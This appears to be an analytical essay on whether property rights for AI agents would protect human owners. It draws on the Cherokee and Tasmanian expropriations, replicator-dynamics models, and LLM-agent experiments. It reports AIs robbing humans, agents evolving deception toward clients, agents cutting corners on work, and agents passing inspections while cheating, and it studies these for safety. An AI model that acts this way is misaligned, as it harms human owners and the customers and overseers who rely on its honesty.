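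Assadi thinks that refusing AIs rights would draw attention to this division, just as slavery drew attention to the division between slaves and free people. After the Haitian Revolution, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained in Haiti. Mixed organisations could blur the division, since humans and AIs who work together have common property to protect. How much this helps depends on what they share. If humans only own shares in a company that AIs run, someone could transfer the shares to AIs without interrupting the company's operations. But if the AIs rent their buildings and servers from a human pension fund, robbing the fund could interrupt their own business.

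Assadi also points out that owners of very different sophistication already live together peacefully. Amazon has far better lawyers and software than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but the man is safe from expropriation, largely because Amazon doesn't control the courts and police. This example would be reassuring if humans continued to run the courts and police, but it is little evidence of what would happen if AIs enforced the law.

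### What a theft from humans would reveal

In practice, other AIs would need to judge whether an AI that robs humans is likely to rob them too. Suppose one AI in ten would rob anybody, human or AI, and the other nine would never rob another AI. The likelihood then depends on how many of those nine would rob a human given the chance.

| Share of the nine that would rob a human | Chance that an AI that robbed a human would also rob AIs | The same chance if it passes an inspection |
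|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| All | 10% | 1% |

If AIs rarely rob humans, the others have a selfish reason to avoid one that does, because it may rob them too. Once such theft is normal, they can't infer from it how an AI treats other AIs. The first few thefts therefore matter most. If they go unpunished and more AIs join in, each further theft is less of a warning, and human property could quickly lose its protection.

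The last column allows for the mind inspections that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. It assumes that an inspection catches nine in ten of the AIs that would rob humans and AIs alike, and passes every AI that wouldn't rob other AIs. In the second row, passing the inspection brings the thief's risk back to 10 per cent, where it was before the theft. A thief could then rob humans and still show other AIs that it was safe to do business with.

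Assadi accepts that the case for property rights depends on this point, and claims only that the case holds if AIs still have to predict one another's actions from past behaviour. Assadi expects they will, but even imperfect inspection might weaken the argument, as the table shows.

Humans could benefit from inspection too if they could do it reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Humans could ask an AI to check for them, but they would first have to know which AI to trust.

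### The Cherokee

If expropriation frightens every owner, people who take land from outsiders should become less confident of keeping their own. Assadi discusses two cases that can test this prediction, starting with the removal of the Cherokee from the south-eastern United States.

By the late 1820s the Cherokee had farms, mills, a newspaper, a written constitution and treaties with the federal government. Georgia wanted their land, and in 1832 the state gave it away to white settlers in a lottery while the Cherokee still lived there. The principal chief, John Ross, came home in 1835 to find a lottery winner in possession of his house. That December a minority faction signed a treaty giving up the nation's remaining land in the region, without the approval of Ross or the national council. In 1838 and 1839 the army forced most of the Cherokee to move to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands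 died.

Assadi doubts that this was in the Americans' interest, because it made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened the wars that followed. The Second Seminole War, which began in 1835 when Seminoles in Florida resisted removal, gives this some support, since it cost the federal government at least 30 million dollars. But these costs arose because other possible victims were afraid, whereas Assadi's general argument requires the settlers to have feared for their own property.

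There is little sign that landowners expected to lose their land. Federal land sales rose from about $5 million in 1834 to about $25 million in 1836. Easy credit and high cotton prices drove much of this boom, so sales are only a rough measure of what landowners expected, but people who expected to lose their land would hardly have borrowed money to buy more. Historians mostly blame the market crash of 1837 on banking, credit and cotton prices.

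The law helps explain the settlers' confidence. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Native nations had a right to occupy their land but couldn't give private buyers a title that American courts would recognise. A settler who got his land from the government could see the Cherokee lose theirs without doubting his own title. The Cherokee's position resembles that of the peasant in Hadfield and Weingast's example, because the rules were public and fairly predictable but gave little protection to people whose help the settlers didn't need.

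Assadi observes that expropriation often happens between groups that don't share a legal system. The Cherokee had some access to American courts but were still expropriated. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Samuel Worcester, a white missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living on Cherokee land without a state licence, but Georgia kept him in prison until the following year. An AI that sided with humans against other AIs might be treated as Worcester was.

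Assadi describes removal as President Jackson's break with Jefferson's policy, under which the Cherokee would take up modern farming and need less land. The break was less sharp than this implies, because in 1802, while Jefferson was president, the federal government promised Georgia that it would end Native land titles in the state once it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms.

### Tasmania

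Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which it was clearly rational for colonists to take everything. In this account, thousands of years of isolation had left the Tasmanians with very little technology and no authorities who could negotiate. The colonists defeated them in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out.

Parts of this account are wrong. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians died in exile, but they did not die out, and thousands of their descendants live in Tasmania today. The two sides could also bargain. The historian Henry Reynolds has emphasised that George Augustus Robinson, acting for the colonial government, negotiated with Aboriginal leaders and persuaded the last groups to stop fighting. In 1846, survivors on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, mentioning this agreement and saying they had kept their side of it. But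 the Aboriginal people had no way to make the colonists keep their promises, and humans might have the same problem with much more powerful AIs.

The colonists' property became more secure after the removal. In the 1820s Aboriginal fighters had burned huts, speared livestock and killed colonists. In 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts, but they captured almost nobody. The raids largely ended once Robinson persuaded the remaining groups to leave.

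As Assadi would predict, each expropriation of land made another more likely, but the next victims were again Aboriginal people, not colonists. In 1835, graziers from Tasmania began occupying Aboriginal land around what is now Melbourne. One of them, John Batman, claimed to have bought a large area from its Aboriginal owners, but the governor of New South Wales declared the purchase void and treated the land as the Crown's.

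Two cases are too few to settle the question, and conquerors have often taken less. Assadi notes that the British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and that conquerors tend to take more when the gap in sophistication is larger. The British also relied on Indian soldiers, officials and princes to govern, so they had practical reasons to leave some property alone. Assadi concludes that humans would be in most danger if a very powerful and separate society of AIs appeared suddenly. If AIs joined mixed organisations gradually, human owners might keep their property for as long as the AIs depended on them. The Cherokee and Tasmanian cases give little reason to think that the AIs' fear of being next would protect human owners once that dependence ended.

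### Groups that punish their own members

AIs might also protect humans for a reason that doesn't require them to fear one another. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin describe two ways in which ethnic groups can keep the peace. In the first, people behave because they fear that a dispute between two individuals will quickly spread to both groups. In the second, each group ignores wrongs by members of the other group because it expects the culprits' own group to find and punish them.

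People often know their own group better than outsiders do, and the second arrangement takes advantage of this. Similarly, the forty-nine firms might find it easier than human detectives would to work out which AI had robbed the pension fund.

The United States once promised the Cherokee similar protection. In the Treaty of Hopewell (1785), it agreed to punish citizens who robbed or murdered Cherokee people as if the victims had been citizens, and to stop protecting settlers who stayed on Cherokee land. Settlers kept coming, and Assadi attributes the removal of the Cherokee partly to the government's lack of police to keep settlers out. But by the 1830s the Cherokee also had little power to penalize the government for failing to do so.

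For AIs to punish one another on humans' behalf, humans would have to notice a theft and be able to tell that an AI had committed it, even if they didn't know which one. They would also need to be able to withhold something valuable from AIs in general until the AIs punished the thief. The AIs would have to believe that humans would carry out this threat and would resume normal dealings once the thief was punished.

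Suppose business with humans is worth 3 a year to each of fifty AI firms. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, losing it for good would cost each firm 60, or 3,000 in total, so the firms would gain a great deal by spending 100 to punish the thief. A firm acting alone would lose money, since it would spend 100 to save 60, so the firms would need a common fund or a hired enforcer. If AIs later came to need humans much less, and the business were worth only 0.05 a year to each firm, losing it would cost the fifty firms 50 in total, and they would do better to let the thief go.

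Cutting off every AI would also hurt humans and honest firms. A thief that could manage without human customers might even rob people to make humans stop trading with its rivals. Humans who owned power stations, land or chip factories could make a serious threat as long as AIs depended on these things and had not seized them. The retired teachers could not, because the thief already has their servers and money. Other humans would have to make the threat for them and bear the losses.

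## Whether competition among agents favours rule-keepers

For the policing claim to hold, some AI owners must start out willing to pay for punishment, and they must also keep up with owners that obey the rules but leave the punishing to others. If thefts are common, the firms that punish may own less and less of the market, even if none of them becomes less willing to punish.

### How one kind of agent replaces another

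This kind of selection could work in several ways. Developers decide what behaviour to train into their next model and drop models that sell badly. Customers decide which agents to hire. People can copy a successful agent's weights or instructions, and some agents may be able to copy themselves. If AIs had property rights, an agent could also reinvest its profits and come to control more of the economy without anyone choosing or copying it.

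*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) gives an early version of the argument that selection will produce selfish AIs. Hendrycks imagines careful companies telling their agents never to break the law, while less careful ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. Hendrycks concludes that the second kind will generally do better, and that competition between companies and between militaries will spread such agents even if some developers build altruistic ones.

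The option to break rules is worth having only if the agent is good at judging when it will get away with it. It can also be a handicap. A pension fund would rather give server access to an agent it knows won't steal, so an agent that could prove this about itself would get work that others couldn't.

People also disagree about how much humans control AI evolution. Maarten Boudry objected that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to dangerous evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they distinguish "breeding", in which humans decide which systems to copy, from an "ecosystem", in which AI systems evolve without human control. They argue that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. AI agents that own property would fall between the two, since humans would still train them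 but wouldn't have to approve the growth of their wealth.

### Defectors, enforcers and compliers

The standard model of selection is the replicator equation. Let *x* be a type's share of the population, *f* its payoff and *f̄* the average payoff of the whole population. Then

rate of change of *x* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*).

A type of agent gains market share in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For example, a type with a tenth of the market and a payoff 0.5 above average gains share at a rate of 5 percentage points per unit of time.

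Suppose a market has three types of agent. Defectors rob others. Enforcers keep the rules and punish defectors. Compliers keep the rules but never punish, so they are second-order free-riders. Let *d* and *e* be the shares of defectors and enforcers. Payoffs are measured relative to a complier's, so losses from theft, which fall on all types equally, cancel out.

| Type | Payoff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
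| Defector | 3 − 5*e* | Gains 3 from theft and pays a fine that rises with the share of enforcers |
| Enforcer | −*d* | Pays more for punishment when there are more defectors |
| Complier | 0 | Neither steals nor punishes |

Defection stops being worthwhile once enforcers make up more than 60 per cent of the market, but compliers do better than enforcers whenever there are any defectors.

Suppose the market starts with 80 per cent enforcers and 20 per cent compliers, and new defectors then take over 5 per cent of it. A defector's payoff is 3 − 3.8 = −0.8, so the defectors die out. While they last, punishing them lowers the enforcers' payoff but not the compliers', so enforcers have 79 per cent of the market by the time the defectors have gone. The two remaining types then do equally well, so nothing restores the lost percentage point. The table shows what happens if further waves of the same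 size arrive, each after the last has died out.

| Wave of defectors | Enforcers' share afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 77.9% |
| 3 | 76.7% |
| 4 | 75.4% |
| 5 | 73.8% |
| 6 | 71.8% |
| 7 | 69.3% |
| 8 | 64.8% |
| 9 | Defectors take over |

The decline speeds up because fines shrink as the number of enforcers falls, so each wave lasts longer and the enforcers lose more. When the ninth wave starts, enforcers are at about 61.5 per cent, and the defectors at first do worse than the compliers. But the defectors survive long enough for the enforcers to fall below 60 per cent, and then defectors spread through the whole market. In reality, theft would pay less once there were few honest agents left to rob, so the takeover would probably be less complete.

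This market would look safe to an outside observer until it was nearly too late, because eight waves of theft fail and, between waves, a market with 65 per cent enforcers is as peaceful as one with 80 per cent.

### What could keep enforcers in business

A small advantage for enforcers would be enough to stop the decline. Suppose customers prefer to deal with enforcers, which gives each enforcer an extra 0.05. Enforcers then gain on compliers whenever defectors have less than 5 per cent of the market, so they can recover between waves. But a complier could claim to be an enforcer and collect the same premium until the next theft.

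The premium can be small because an agent that punishes makes a sacrifice only when somebody defects, while one that contributes to a common project makes a sacrifice all the time. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) builds on this difference. In its model, competition between groups can therefore sustain punishment in larger groups than it can sustain cooperation without punishment. A market full of enforcers might likewise outgrow markets where theft is common, but its advantage would shrink if compliers could easily move in from elsewhere and enjoy the protection.

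Imitation could also help. Henrich and Boyd (2001) show that even a weak tendency to copy the majority can stabilise punishment. When defectors are rare, enforcers and compliers earn almost the same, so a slight preference for copying the majority can outweigh the difference in earnings. Developers who copied common industry practice could preserve enforcers in this way, but they could equally preserve compliers if most agents were already compliers.

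Another answer is to punish the compliers. Boyd and Richerson (1992) found in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that agents who punish only defectors may coexist with agents who leave the punishing to others. But a "moralistic" strategy, which also punishes those who fail to punish, can be stable if the penalties are large enough. In the example, suppose a complier pays a fine of 2*e* for each defector it ignores. With enforcers at 70 per cent, ignoring a defector costs an average of 1.4 and punishing it costs 1. Enforcers then gain on compliers during every wave, unless fining the compliers is expensive. If enforcers fall below half the market, the average fine is less than the cost of punishing and the advantage disappears.

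Boyd and Richerson's "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" shows that moralistic punishment can stabilise almost any costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. AI owners could use the same fines to punish any agent that helped a human court trace stolen money, and any agent that refused to join in the punishment. Selection might then produce a market with strictly enforced rules that left the retired teachers with nothing.

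In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd (2004) looked for a punishment that doesn't leave the punisher worse off. In their model, members of a group decide whether to contribute to a common project, and later have many chances to help one another. Members who contributed refuse to help those who didn't. By refusing, they keep what they would have given and don't harm their reputations, so they do better than members who contribute but help everyone. This works if the future help is worth more than the contribution, and if members know who contributed. A group whose members ignore contributions when deciding whom to help can also be stable, so something else has to lead members to make help depend on contributing.

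Panchanathan and Boyd's answer fits trade among the fifty firms less well. A firm that refuses to help the thief saves itself an expense, but one that refuses to sell to the thief usually gives up a profit. The answer applies best to favours such as emergency loans or spare computing power, which firms give in the hope of getting help later.

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles (2010) modelled agents that first signal whether they are willing to punish, then do so only if enough others are willing. According to ScienceBlog's *Coordinated punishment leads to increased cooperation in large*, earlier models assumed that punishers act separately and unconditionally, so a lone punisher would lose a lot and achieve little. The blogger Dienekes (2010), in *co ordinated punishment and evolution*, compares the new model to a sheriff who assembles a posse. Each member runs less risk than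 the sheriff would alone, and the posse is more likely to succeed.

In the earlier asset calculation, the theft cost each of fifty owners 16.7, and punishing the thief cost 100. If seven owners split the cost of punishment, each pays 14.3 and has a net gain of 2.4. An owner that acts only when six others will join it never has to pay the full 100, so such owners can survive while they are rare. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also assume that the total cost of punishing falls as more punishers take part, which would increase the seven owners' gain.

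Once there are more than seven willing owners, though, each would do better to leave punishment to the others. Selection would therefore tend to produce a mixture of owners who punish and owners who only comply, which may be enough for the market. It is harder to get seven willing owners into the same market in the first place. A developer could do this by deploying seven copies of one agent, but a gang of thieves could start the same way.

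### Selection when the rules enforce themselves

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how selection among language models changes when a mechanism makes cooperation worthwhile. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each one to maximise its own points.

The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from $2 to $5. Both received the lower price, but the player who named it got $2 extra and the other lost $2. Both would do well at $5, but each had a reason to undercut the other, all the way down to $2.

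Tewolde and colleagues added four mechanisms in turn. Under repetition, players kept the same partner, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, they met new partners and saw those partners' recent records. Under mediation, they could let a mediator with a published plan choose their moves. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's moves. Players proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

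The table averages the results over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of a replicator equation, as if users kept switching to models that earned more.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of all six models | After selection |
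|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Selection drove out the more cooperative agents. With a mechanism, selection increased cooperation, because models that kept defecting, or that couldn't work out how to use the mechanism, earned less and became a smaller share of the population. Under mediation, GPT-4o would earn 0.25 against the final population, while the best model earned 1.00.

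This is the best evidence so far that competition can favour AI agents that keep agreements. In the three-type example, defectors also die out when defection is unprofitable. But CoopEval has no equivalent of that example's enforcers. Software carries out the mediator's plan and makes the contract's payments. The agents design the contracts and vote on them, but they never have to pay for enforcement or for defending the software against an agent that wants to switch it off. The results therefore can't show whether agents would maintain such a mechanism themselves.

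Repeated games need no outside enforcer, and selection raised cooperation in them from 0.59 to 0.99. But each player was responding to a partner that had cheated that same player, whereas a firm that punishes a thief for robbing a pension fund is responding to a theft from someone else.

Reputation is closer to the firms' situation, and it was the weakest mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues give no selection result for it, because partners changed every round and there was no simple way to set one model against another. The agents also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. If AI owners did the same, building a good reputation would be a waste of money.

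Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under most of these mechanisms, but universal defection remains one too. Their selection process uses six fixed models and introduces no new types, whereas the damage in the three-type example came from new defectors arriving repeatedly. A population of cooperators that has stopped meeting defectors may have lost the ability to deal with them.

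### Selection without an outside enforcer

The first experiments on selection among language-model agents are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which a donor could give away some of its resources and the recipient got double the amount. After twelve rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, while those running on GPT-4o became less generous. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs, where the first generation gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of its resources, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three.

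In another version, an agent could spend resources to punish another, which then lost twice that amount. The Claude agents became richer, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became poorer. Vallinder and Hughes can't say how much selection contributed to the change in any of these groups, since new agents may tend to write more generous or meaner strategies than the ones they read.

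More recent tests have produced mixed results. For *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Twelve agents then competed in a Moran process, a model of selection. In this process, more successful agents are more likely to be copied, each copy replaces another agent, and the process ends when only one type is left. The table shows how often the aggressive type won in each of twelve combinations of model and prompt. If payoffs made no difference, its chance of winning would equal its starting share of the agents.

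| Start | Aggressive agents' starting share | How often they won | The same, with a tenth of moves flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each type | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| Aggressive majority | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Aggressive agents did worse than chance in every case when everyone's moves came out as intended. Random mistakes always helped them, probably because strategies that retaliate against cheating also retaliate against accidents. AI owners will make mistakes about who robbed whom, so their market would be closer to the last column. The starting point also matters, as it did in the three-type example. That is a reason to get the rules working before the defectors arrive.

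Repeated games between two players are a favourable case for cooperation, since each player can retaliate directly. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users of AI assistants who tended to copy the settings of users that earned more. The assistants played games such as a public goods game in groups of 4 or 64, and saw how many members had cooperated but not which ones. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly.

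This is unsurprising, because the common pot only doubled. For each unit it put in, a member got back half a unit in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The assistants also couldn't identify defectors, so they couldn't punish or avoid them. AI owners would usually know whom they were dealing with, but they would have the same problem with a thief that hid its identity.

In the theoretical part of *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), larger payoffs increased the advantage of defectors in a population whose members copy successful strategies. The language models in the same study became more cooperative as payoffs grew. The two results are compatible because the models weren't under selection. Under selection, agents that cooperate more when more is at stake could still lose out to a few that don't.

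Selection on whole groups is more favourable to punishment. The computer search by Niranjani and colleagues kept the rules that worked best for the group, and it found one that required agents to punish low contributors. In another of their games, it found a rule never to attack unless attacked. An agent that gave up some of its own payoff to punish others could still fall behind its neighbours, but the search did not select rules on that basis. A developer that ran an entire marketplace and kept whichever set of agents produced the most trade would also be selecting on groups, while customers who hire agents one at a time would be selecting on individuals.

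### When cheating pays because nobody checks

Markets reward reliability when customers can tell whether they got what they paid for, and when an agent loses more by failing them than it saves. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how much these conditions matter. They put twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, into a market for answers to arithmetic problems. An agent earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

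In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent needed to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In the other market, wrong answers were not fined, but agents paid 1 for each token (a word or part of one) they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Agents that worked through the problem spent too much and went bankrupt, and the survivors had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

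Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, which could be chance or could mean that rewording tends to make instructions more careful. The same cause may explain some of the improvement in the market with fines, but it can't explain the collapse in the other market, which went in the opposite direction.

No agent in this experiment decided to cut corners. The agents didn't know how the market paid them, received no feedback and had no memory. Enforcement could disappear from a market of AI owners in the same way, without any owner deciding to stop. If customers paid only for cheap computing power, firms that had careful security teams and regularly sued thieves would go out of business more often, and the firms that replaced them would copy the survivors.

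*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which clients could not check what agents said about themselves. The agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios, and a client chose between them on those statements alone. After a session, each agent revised its own instructions once. When the agents had no instructions on whether they could lie, GPT-5's success rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent after the revision, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

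Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins under competition. Their experiment stops when the client picks a winner, so no client discovers that the work is late or badly done, and no agent loses future business. It also tests one round of self-improvement and does not model a population in which some agents replace others. Agents that revised their instructions with honesty as a goal still won often, and Gemini won every time. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session after this revision, compared with fewer than four after an unguided one, so their wins are weak evidence of how a truly honest agent would do.

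Even when customers or courts catch cheats, they may not catch enough of them. Suppose honest firms grow by 5 per cent a year and cheats by 7 per cent, and each year the courts catch a certain share of the cheats and confiscate everything they own.

| Cheats caught each year | Growth of honest firms' total wealth over 30 years | Growth of cheats' total wealth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3 times | 5.6 times |
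| 1.9% | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| 3% | 4.3 times | 3.1 times |

If the courts catch 1 per cent of cheats a year, a quarter of the cheats lose everything within 30 years, but cheats as a group still grow faster than honest firms. Agents of the kind Hendrycks describes, which try not to get caught, would spread in this market, but they would die out if the courts caught 3 per cent a year. Customers who choose firms by their past results would make the problem worse, because they see only the cheats that are still in business, each of which has grown 7.6-fold.

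Customers would find it harder still to reward enforcement, because a firm's willingness to punish thieves shows only after a theft, and a firm that has never punished anyone can say it never had the chance. An insurer could stage thefts and charge lower premiums to firms that responded, but this would work only if the firms couldn't tell staged thefts from real ones.
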